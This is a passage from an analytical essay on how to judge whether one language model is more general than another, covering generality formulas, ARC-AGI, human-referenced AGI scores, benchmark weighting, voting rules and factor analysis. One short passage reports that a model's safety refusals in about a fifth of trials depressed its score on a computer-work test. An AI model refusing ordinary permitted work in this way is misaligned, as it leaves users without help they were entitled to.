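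The formula measures how far a model's successes lie from their own average difficulty, so a model scores lower if it can do both very easy and very hard tasks. Dividing by the total number of successes, as in an ordinary variance, would not fix this, because the squared spread would still grow with H, as H²/12. Failing more tasks can even raise the score. If the model with H = 9 started failing half the tasks at every difficulty, its score would rise from 0.13 to 0.18.

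Dhar and colleagues credit the link between generality and spread to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but the 2021 paper used a different formula:

S² = 2∫ h ψ(h) dh − (∫ ψ(h) dh)²

For a clean cut-off at H, both terms equal H², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite, whatever the value of H. When success never rises with difficulty, we can treat the model as having a breaking point that varies from one occasion to another, with ψ(h) as the probability that it lies above h. The formula then gives the variance of the breaking point, which is zero for a model with a clean cut-off because it always breaks at the same difficulty.

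The 2021 paper pairs generality with a separate measure, capability, which is the area under the curve. The two formulas give very different results for four simple models:

| What the model solves | Capability | Generality, Dhar and colleagues | Generality, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 3 | 3 | 0.67 | infinite |
| Everything up to difficulty 9 | 9 | 0.13 | infinite |
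| Half the tasks at every difficulty up to 9 | 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Only tasks between difficulties 8 and 9 | 1 | 3.46 | 0.25 |

The 2025 formula ranks a specialist that fails every easy task as the most general of the four. The 2021 formula does not, but it still ranks the specialist slightly above the model that solves half of everything. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also provide a rescaled version that accounts for capability and runs from −1 to +1. With difficulties from 0 to 9, the specialist scores −1 and the model that solves half of everything scores 0.

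They use two imaginary test-takers, who both average 62.5% on six tasks, to show why a measure of generality has to account for difficulty. One gets some questions right in every task, and the other fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. When the questions are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general, because it answers the easy questions reliably and fails the hard ones, while the first misses questions at every level.

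The 2021 measure is a good account of consistency, but it can't be the whole meaning of "more general intelligence". A program that can do only trivial tasks, and does all of them, has infinite generality. Improvement can also lower the score. Suppose a model solves everything up to difficulty 3, and its successor solves all of that plus half of the tasks between 3 and 9. The successor's generality drops from infinite to 0.33. This is consistent with the measure's design, which separates capability from generality so that one can rise while the other falls. But anyone who wants a single ranking still has to decide how to combine the two.

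Consistency also depends on how difficulty is rated. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, and tried two ways of rating how hard each flower was to classify. The most capable program was a neural network under one rating and a linear method under the other, and the most general program changed too. The problem is worse for language models, because what is hard for a person may be easy for a model, and vice versa.

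### What a ready-made definition has to do

Anyone who adopts an existing definition still has to judge whether it is a good one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026; Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo, not the co-author of the *Nature* essay) borrows four tests for this from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition should stay reasonably close to the everyday concept, be exact, help scientists discover general laws, and be simple. Carnap thought that such a definition could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. For example, zoologists made "fish" a more useful term by excluding whales, which some people had called fish.

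Carnap concluded that people used "probability" for two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a statement and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. If "general intelligence" is like that, someone who ranks A first and someone who ranks B first may both be right. The 2025 spread formula is exact and fairly simple, as Carnap's tests require, but it can rate a model as less general after the model learns to solve harder tasks as well, and hardly anyone would use the word that way.

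### Success in every possible environment

The most ambitious definition covers every task at once. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts. An environment is whatever it acts in, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole simulated world, and it gives the agent rewards. They turned the description into a formula for the intelligence of an agent, π:

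Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. The sum includes every environment that a program could produce.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because intelligent people prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58. Breadth matters a great deal under this definition, so Deep Blue would score very low. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine can do nothing in the others.

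The remaining choice is the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, just as a task may take one line in one programming language and fifty in another. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

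Hutter later helped show how large the effect could be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an environment in which the agent receives either the maximum reward forever or nothing, depending on its first action. With a suitable choice of weights, this environment can count for 99.9% of the total. Agents that begin with the right action then score above 0.999, and the rest score below 0.001. More generally, for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

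These are extreme choices, and the paper describes the machines behind its main examples as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking out the natural ones. A 2010 proposal to favour machines that other machines can easily simulate failed because the calculation had no stable answer.

One model dominates another if it does at least as well on every task family and better on at least one. If GPT-4 dominated GPT-3.5, nobody would need to weigh one family against another to compare them. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other if every environment a computer could produce counts as a family. At the point where two agents first act differently, some environment always rewards one of them forever and gives the other nothing. Researchers can therefore find dominance only within a limited set of tasks, and they have to state the limits.

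The definition can't be used directly to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K(μ) with a measure of complexity that also takes running time into account, which would make approximate tests possible. GPT-4 would probably do better than GPT-3.5 on most samples of simple environments, but the testers would still have to choose the sample and the machine.

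### Learning new tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. By this definition, two models equally good at chess would differ in intelligence if one needed a hundred games to reach that level and the other a million.

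Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks apply this idea to puzzles meant to be new to the test-taker. In the first two versions, the test-taker must infer an unstated rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The third version, launched in March 2026, puts the test-taker in an interactive game without explaining the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of this year's competition, released on December 4. Four teams scored above 85% on the private test for ARC-AGI-2, and the winner reached 91.25%, up from 24.03% the previous year. The winning score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%.

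Competition entries only have to solve ARC-AGI puzzles, not write essays or answer legal questions, so an entry can do very well by Chollet's standard on this kind of task and still have almost no breadth. Chollet's definition refers to learning over some range of tasks, and ARC-AGI covers a small part of the range that the Microsoft team had in mind.

The results also depend on what counts as the system being tested. A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, software that passes it the game and returns its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter for the developer's own system, the same model scored 99.9%, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,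 has since reached 100% with an adapter.

It is reasonable to let a model remember what it has just tried, as a person would, but two models tested with different harnesses (the software that runs a model during a test) could easily be ranked in the wrong order. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 did much better once the harness retained its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 solved all six with the new settings.

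Efficiency needs a unit as well. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, which is useful to a buyer but differs from Chollet's definition. If computing becomes cheaper, the same model solves the same puzzles for less money without learning any faster. Counting examples or attempts would be closer to the definition but would still leave out what the model had learned in training, which OpenAI never disclosed for GPT-4.

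ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came too late to rank GPT-4 against GPT-3.5 while those models were current, and the tests would probably have been too hard to separate them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) cites a score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2 for a version of GPT-5. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are much older and would probably both have scored close to zero, and a tie near zero would not have shown that they learned equally well.

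### Matching an educated adult

Some researchers take human abilities as the standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. Gary Marcus, the critic of language models, is one of the authors. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of studying correlations between people's test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100:

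| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The paper acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system could score 90 with no ability to store new memories, a condition the paper compares to amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same objection, asking whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be generally intelligent.

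Fourati replaces the simple average with a family of stricter ones, in which strength in one ability makes up less and less for weakness in another. Averaging over the whole family reduces GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (in Fourati's version of the figures) to 24. Fourati cites as support that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4, except under the strictest averages, where both scores round to zero.

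The order is so stable because GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven of these ten abilities and the same on the other three. Any set of positive weights therefore puts GPT-5 ahead, and for this pair the choice of weights changes only the size of the gap.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored no model older than GPT-4, so there is no published test of the 2023 claim under their definition. But GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing, so any lead over GPT-3.5 would have to come from the other six abilities, which include knowledge, writing and mathematics. A sceptic who attributes GPT-4's advantage to wider knowledge and better prose could accept such a lead without changing their view.

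The zeros also conflict with the Microsoft team's findings. Bubeck took the unicorn drawing as undeniable evidence of reasoning, and the team judged GPT-4 close to human level in vision. The two groups disagree partly because they use the words differently. The Microsoft team had GPT-4 draw by writing code, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues required it to perceive and generate images. GPT-4 could also have got some answers right and still scored zero, because a zero means it earned no credit towards the standard of a well-educated adult. A scale that measures distance from human level may be too coarse at the bottom to separate two early models.

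Using people as the standard brings back the problem of how to rate difficulty. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for a group of questions about letters and words, such as which letter is missing from "do_r". People find those questions trivial and writing much harder, so by human standards GPT-4 is very inconsistent. If researchers rated difficulty by how other language models perform, they might class the questions as hard, and GPT-4 would look more consistent.

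*Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind framework that Legg co-wrote, also uses people as the standard but sorts systems into levels. Krakauer describes it as separating depth, or performance on specific tasks, from breadth across tasks. The levels are based on percentiles, the share of people that a system outperforms. Percentiles are easy to understand, but they depend on which people the system is compared with. A model that beats 90% of adults on a legal exam may beat a much smaller share of lawyers.

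The framework also needs a rule for uneven systems. Suppose that a score of 95 out of 100 beats nine people in ten, 60 beats half and 20 beats almost nobody. B then matches a typical person in all five families, while A does far better than that in three and far worse in two. A's level depends on how many families a general system may fail. The levels are also broad, so the framework would rank GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 only if a boundary fell between them.

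### Whether the term is worth keeping

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the term is too contested to guide research. They think that sharing a word makes researchers believe they agree, so they never debate their aims as they should. They also argue that a vague term makes it easy to present exploration as a test of a hypothesis. One of the co-authors, Talia Ringer, criticised the Microsoft paper in 2023.

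They also object that definitions of intelligence, such as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, contain judgements about which abilities are worth having, and that people present these judgements as purely technical. They are sceptical of ARC-AGI because publicity encourages developers to chase the top score. They recommend replacing the single goal of AGI with several specific ones, chosen by a wider range of people.

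This is a strong case against making AGI the goal of a whole field, but a weaker one against comparing two models. If researchers state in advance that "more general" means success in more of twenty listed task families, others can check their claim even if they dislike the label. Choosing the twenty families still involves value judgements, but readers can see them and object. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend being specific, and the 2023 claim needs the same remedy.

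That claim is naturally read as one about breadth, which is what the Microsoft team meant by "general". The result would depend much less on the reading if one model dominated the other over a stated set of task families. A dominant model has a higher average than its rival under any positive weights, and it passes at least as many families wherever researchers set the pass mark. It may still be less consistent or slower to learn, and those comparisons need their own evidence. If neither model dominates, as with A and B, researchers have to choose between average success and breadth, preferably before they see the scores.

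## Choosing and weighting the tasks

Researchers who take "more general" to mean success in more task families still have to choose the families, and that choice settles part of the definition. If they include coding and chemistry but nothing like calming an angry customer, their measure of general intelligence excludes that skill. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting questions, scoring the answers and combining the scores. Selecting and combining overlap, because leaving out a task family has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

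### Comparisons that need no weights

When one model scores higher than another on every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, although researchers still have to agree on which tasks to include. Public score tables give a rough idea of how often this happens between successive models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores for that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 33 capability tests. GPT-6 Astra leads on all 33, though sometimes by less than half a point. The table has no GPT-5.6 Sol score for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on that exam, against 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, so the missing comparison is on a test where the new model is relatively weak.

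In the same table, Claude Fable 5.1 beats its predecessor, Fable 5, on 10 of the 16 tests they share, ties on one and trails on five. Three of the five are coding tests. If we treat all the coding tests as one family and average them, Fable 5.1 leads 59.1 to 56.6. It still trails on a health test, 58.1% to 60.9%, but OpenAI substituted answers from another model, Claude Opus 5, when Fable 5.1 refused a question, so its score partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

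*AutoLab* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. Three of the newer models did better overall, but one of them, MiMo v2.5 Pro, did worse at programming graphics chips. The fourth, Qwen 3.6 Plus, did worse overall. It is even rarer for a model to beat a rival from another company on every task. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) ranks the model in its title anywhere from first to tenth across about 20 benchmarks.

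These few pairs can't establish a general rate, partly because developers choose many of the tests they publish. Dominance seems more likely when the gap between models is wide, as it is between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also found that later generations could solve a larger share of the tasks on all six benchmarks it covered.

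Small differences in scores can be due to chance. R&D World (2026) published six scores for both Claude Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was ahead on four and behind on two, by 0.2 and 0.4 points. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how efficiently their code runs, counts one model as dominating another if it is statistically significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. But a small test may miss a real loss and record a tie. It would be safer to decide in advance the largest loss that doesn't matter, perhaps two points, and to ask enough questions in each task family to rule out a larger one.

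Dominance also doesn't show where an advantage comes from. Mythos 5 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on three of the four tests for which R&D World gave both scores, and tied it on the fourth. Yet the two are the same trained model, with extra safeguards added to Fable 5, the public version. R&D World attributed Fable 5's lower score on a test of computer work to safety refusals, which occurred in 20.9% of trials. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI published one set of scores that counted refusals as failures and another that included answers from a substitute model. Publishing both is sensible because a refusal is a failure for the user but weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

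### When larger or newer models do worse

Larger models usually do better, but the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which they do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports 11 such datasets and suggests four causes. For example, a model may repeat memorised text instead of following an instruction, or do an easy task that resembles the harder one it was given.

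*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of the tasks, called hindsight neglect. The model has to answer whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the initial examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The next case is one where the outcome doesn't match the odds, such as a player who takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet was still a bad one, but a model that has learned to judge bets by their outcomes will answer that it was worth taking.

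Many of these reversals didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models on the 11 tasks, and on six of the tasks performance fell with size and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on all 11 either followed that pattern or stayed flat. So when a larger model does worse on a task, the cause may be a temporary weakness or just a poor prompt.

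Reversals on single questions are common. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models as judges of search results and found that new versions could lose abilities even when overall accuracy rose. The losses were much larger with one prompt than with another. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which a model's accuracy falls as it reasons for longer.

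A better model will almost never answer every question that a weaker one can, which is a good reason to define dominance over whole families of tasks instead of single questions. Even then, a determined critic can probably find a family on which the better model loses, so it also makes sense to limit the claim to a stated list of families.

### How far the weights can move

Suppose two models, again called A and B, have these scores, so that neither dominates:

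| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 67.5 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 65 |

With equal weights, A leads by 2.5 points. Now let the fourth family have weight w and the other three share the rest equally. A's lead is then

40(1 − w)/3 − 30w

which reaches zero when w is 4/13, or about 31%. Beyond that, B wins.

Test designers can easily cross that line by accident. If the fourth family is logic puzzles and someone adds a very similar set of puzzles as a fifth, each family counts for 20%. Puzzles then make up 40% of the total, and B wins by 64 to 60, although nobody decided that logic was more important. Merging near-copies into one family fixes this, but people can disagree about what counts as a near-copy.

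Reporting the range of weights over which a result holds lets readers who disagree about the exact weights see whether their disagreement matters. In this example, A wins whenever the fourth family weighs less than 25%, however the rest is divided, and B wins whenever it weighs more than 40%. In between, the winner depends on how much weight goes to the first family, where A's lead is largest. If each family weighs between 20% and 30%, A either wins or ties.

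*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) includes in its definition of a benchmark a stated set of weightings that users may ask for, which suits this approach. Researchers could also draw weights at random. If every combination of weights is equally likely, A wins about 66% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 66% chance that A is more intelligent, because nobody has shown that all combinations are equally reasonable.

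A related check is to remove one family at a time. Without the first, B leads by 63.3 to 60, and without the second or third, the models tie. Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied this kind of check to pairs of top models on ten leaderboards. On LiveBench, a set of 21 language-model tasks, removing at most a fifth of the tasks could reverse the order in 36% of pairs. Oh chose the tasks whose removal would most affect the order, so removing tasks at random would reverse fewer pairs. In 39% of pairs, the model with the higher average won no more than 60% of the tasks. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, Oh found that adding more tasks of the same kind didn't help, since results were about as fragile with all 57 subjects as with seven.

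Equal weights depend on how someone divided the tasks into families, so they are no more neutral than any others. Statisticians can instead derive weights from a general factor, but those weights also depend on which tests they include.

### Where the tasks come from

A claim about breadth is meant to cover a whole population of tasks, and the tested tasks are a sample of it. A random sample would be ideal, but nobody has a complete list of mental tasks to draw from, so benchmark designers use other sources, and each leaves some tasks out.

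Experts can write hard questions with checkable answers, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but they tend to leave out tasks that seem too easy and tasks whose answers are a matter of judgement. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. It also criticises the arrangements behind FrontierMath. OpenAI funded the benchmark and agreed only verbally not to train a model on it.

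Real use is a broader source of tasks. On LMArena, users write the questions and vote on the answers. But they mostly ask for things they think a chatbot can do, so the sample depends partly on the abilities of current models. Users also differ in what they want. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that one overall ranking can hide these differences, so a user who tries only the top few models may not like any of them.

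Samples of paid work have obvious practical value. GDPval, for example, uses well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, according to Overchat AI, a company that sells access to chatbots. But much of the difficulty of a job is working out what needs doing, and well-specified tasks leave that out. Samples of paid work also omit unpaid activities, such as settling a quarrel between friends.

If researchers sample tasks from real use or paid work in proportion to how often each occurs, those frequencies become the weights. Routine emails might then count for far more than unfamiliar problems. Such weights are useful to someone deciding which model to buy, but they are harder to defend in a measure of general intelligence.

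Computer programs can generate unlimited tasks, such as the letter series that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used. This is the only case where researchers can define the population of tasks exactly and sample from it at random, but that population excludes any task that a program can't write and mark. Critics can write tasks that nobody else would think of, as entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize did. These tasks are useful for testing a claim of dominance, but researchers can't use them to estimate a success rate because critics look for failures.

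A study could draw task families from several of these sources and report the results for each source separately. If one model led on expert questions, real requests, paid work and generated puzzles, the omissions of any single source would not explain its lead. Separate results would also show whether the models rank differently from one source to another, which an overall average would hide.

### Rankings as votes

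Another way to combine tasks is to rank the models on each one and treat each ranking as a vote. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes replacing the usual average with rules from voting theory. This avoids assuming that ten points in law are worth ten points in mathematics.

But voting has its own problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more candidates, no rule for turning individual rankings into an overall ranking can meet four conditions at once:

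- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter ranks one candidate above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two.
- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) restated the theorem for benchmarks and showed that a popular rule, the mean win rate, breaks the third condition. A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons, across all tasks and rivals, that it wins. With only A and B in the earlier table, A's win rate is 75% and B's is 25%. If we add three weaker models that each score about 60, 60, 50 and 50, B beats them on every family, but A loses to them on the fourth. A's win rate stays at 75% and B's rises to 81%, so B takes first place although neither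 model has changed.

This happens on real benchmarks too. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 models on a world history test by accuracy, speed and brevity. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it.

Deciding each pair of models by majority vote meets the third condition but can produce a circle. On a formal logic test in the same study, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Circles disappeared when every vote came from a measure of accuracy, but those measures differed only in how strictly they matched a model's answer to the correct one. Circles could still appear when the votes come from different task families, because their results can differ much more.

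A majority vote across task families can still compare two models, since Arrow's theorem applies only to three or more. In the earlier example, A beats B by three families to one, and still wins by three to two after someone adds the near-copy. But a majority vote ignores margins, so each of A's ten-point leads counts as much as B's thirty-point lead.

Averages use margins, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them, but they are sensitive to how widely each task spreads the scores. If half the answer key for the first family is replaced with random answers, A's lead there shrinks from 20 points to about 10, and A and B now tie overall. Zhang and Hardt used changes like this to test benchmarks that rank models by average score. They searched for the changes that would disrupt each ranking most, then compared the amount of disruption with the benchmark's diversity, which measures how much the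 order of the models varies between tasks. Diversity runs from 0, when every task gives the same order, to 1, when the orders are random.

The more diverse benchmarks were much less stable. Zhang and Hardt could reverse the order of 12% of the pairs of models on SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 for benchmarks that use averages. It was 0.61 for those that use win rates, whose rankings Zhang and Hardt disrupted by adding weaker models.

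These are worst cases, since the search could replace nearly all the answers to a task. The trade-off also follows partly from the setup, because if the models rank in the same order on every task, changing the tasks' influence can't alter that order. It is still a problem for anyone claiming that a model is more general, because such a claim needs varied tasks, and that is when the order depends most on how researchers combine them, unless one model does best on every task.

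The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can cheat. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to train on to reach first place. For a typical model, it was 13 if the leaderboard used averages and 22 if it used win rates. Win rates are therefore harder to rig, even though they are the most vulnerable to added models, so no rule is best for every purpose.

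### Benchmarks that suit current models

A test on which every model scores 99% doesn't help anyone choose between them, so developers stop using it. According to R&D World, Anthropic regards GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as saturated and plans to stop reporting scores on it. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) studied 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. On 27 of them, at least one of the companies had a model that scored above 80%. Fifteen of the other 25 had appeared in 2025 and eight in 2024. The three companies had adopted no new benchmarks for reading comprehension or common sense after 2023.

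Dropping tasks that have become too easy is a sensible way to tell new models apart, but it leaves a biased sample for measuring breadth. Suppose there are 100 task families. An old model can do 60 of them, and a new model can do the same 60 and ten more. Developers drop the 60 and test both models on the ten that only the new model can do and ten that neither can do. The old model scores 0% and the new one 50%, although they can do 60% and 70% of all the families. The scores rank the models correctly but show a gap of 50 percentage points instead of 10. The same selection can distort measured trends over time.

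The ranking can also be wrong. If the new model can no longer do 15 of the 60 easy families, it can do only 55 in total, fewer than the old model. The reported scores are still 50% for the new model and 0% for the old one, because nobody has retested the easy families. Losses that large are probably rare, but a suite that excludes old tasks can't detect them.

A study of breadth should therefore keep a random sample of the tasks that developers have dropped, along with some that no model can yet do. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it could also use benchmarks that researchers published before either model existed, since nobody could have picked those to suit GPT-4. But the older a benchmark is, the more likely its questions and answers were in the training data.

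## Testing whether one general factor explains the scores

Researchers can derive the weights from the scores instead of choosing them. If models that do well in law also tend to do well in coding and mathematics, a single number for each model may account for most of the differences between them. Factor analysis is the standard way to look for such a number, and it is the main way researchers have tried to find general intelligence without defining it first. Spearman devised it for the 1904 study of schoolchildren, and several teams have since applied it to language models. They usually find one dominant factor, but it is much less clear what that factor is or what it implies about any particular model.

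### From a table of scores to a general factor

The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Tests differ in difficulty and in how widely the models' scores vary, so the researcher first standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. A standardised score of 1 then means the model scored one standard deviation above the average for that test.

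The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. If all the correlations are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Spearman reasoned that if two tests share only one ability, their correlation should equal the product of each test's correlation with that ability. If the ability correlates at 0.9 with a vocabulary test and 0.8 with an arithmetic test, the two tests should correlate at 0.72. Four tests have six correlations between them but only four unknown correlations with the ability, so the scores can contradict the theory. If one dimension accounts for much of the variation the tests share, it is a general factor.

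A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue.

Suppose five standardised tests each have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at 0.8. The tests are interchangeable, so the first principal component gives each the same weight, 1/√5. The sum of the five scores has a variance of 21, with 5 coming from the tests themselves and 0.8 from each of the 20 ordered pairs. Multiplying by the squared weight, 1/5, gives a first eigenvalue of 4.2. That is 84% of the total variance of 5, and the other four components account for 4% each.

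A test's loading is its correlation with the component. All five tests here have a loading of 0.92. A model's score on the component is the weighted sum of its standardised scores. Because the weights are equal here, this sum is the model's average standardised score on a different scale.

The first component accounts for 84% of the variance, but it would account for 20% even if the five tests were completely unrelated. It also picks up some variation specific to each test, including luck. Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variation the tests share. In this example, a factor that correlates with each test at √0.8, or about 0.89, reproduces all the correlations and accounts for 80% of the variance. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable.

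Researchers also have to decide how many dimensions to keep. A simple rule is to keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, because they account for more variation than a single test does. A stricter method, called parallel analysis, is to keep only those whose eigenvalues are larger than you would usually get from a table of random scores of the same size.

### How strong the factor is

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. All correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In people, mental tests usually correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

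Part of the difference comes from measurement error. Tests for people are short, and the people taking them get tired or lose concentration. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as only 0.48. The language-model tests had a median reliability of 0.97, partly because some contained thousands of questions. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests, so reliability is probably not the whole explanation.

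The tests were also similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Three tests of knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly the same test. Ilić and Gignac dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the other questions in the same test. Test designers often do this, but it also tends to raise the correlations between tests.

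They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor: reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model gave impossible results, including negative variances. They settled on a model with a general factor, a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They chose it partly because it fitted these scores, so it needs checking on new ones.

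Ilić and Gignac called the result a general factor of "ability" because they couldn't tell whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. In their view, an intelligence test needs unfamiliar problems, but most of the tests covered subjects that people learn at school or work, and models may have learned them in training. Similarly, a pupil who is taught well in every subject will do well across a set of exams. Correlations between the results can't show how much of the pupil's success is due to an ability to work out something new.

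*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), a newer analysis of 156 models, found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance in 10 benchmarks. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. Ilić and Gignac's figure is lower, at 65.6%, because it leaves out the variation they assigned to the knowledge factor and the paired tests. Their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so the first component must account for at least (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12, or about 75%, of the variance. The newer figure therefore doesn't mean that the factor has become stronger.

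Other tests might have produced a weaker factor. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, a classic test of human reasoning that uses visual pattern puzzles. The models' scores barely correlated with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.09). Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a single factor would explain less of the variation in scores if many of the tests were like this one.

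Krakauer found the strongest factor but used a much smaller sample. The full table covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, but more than half of it is empty. Only 19 models had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores on these five benchmarks.

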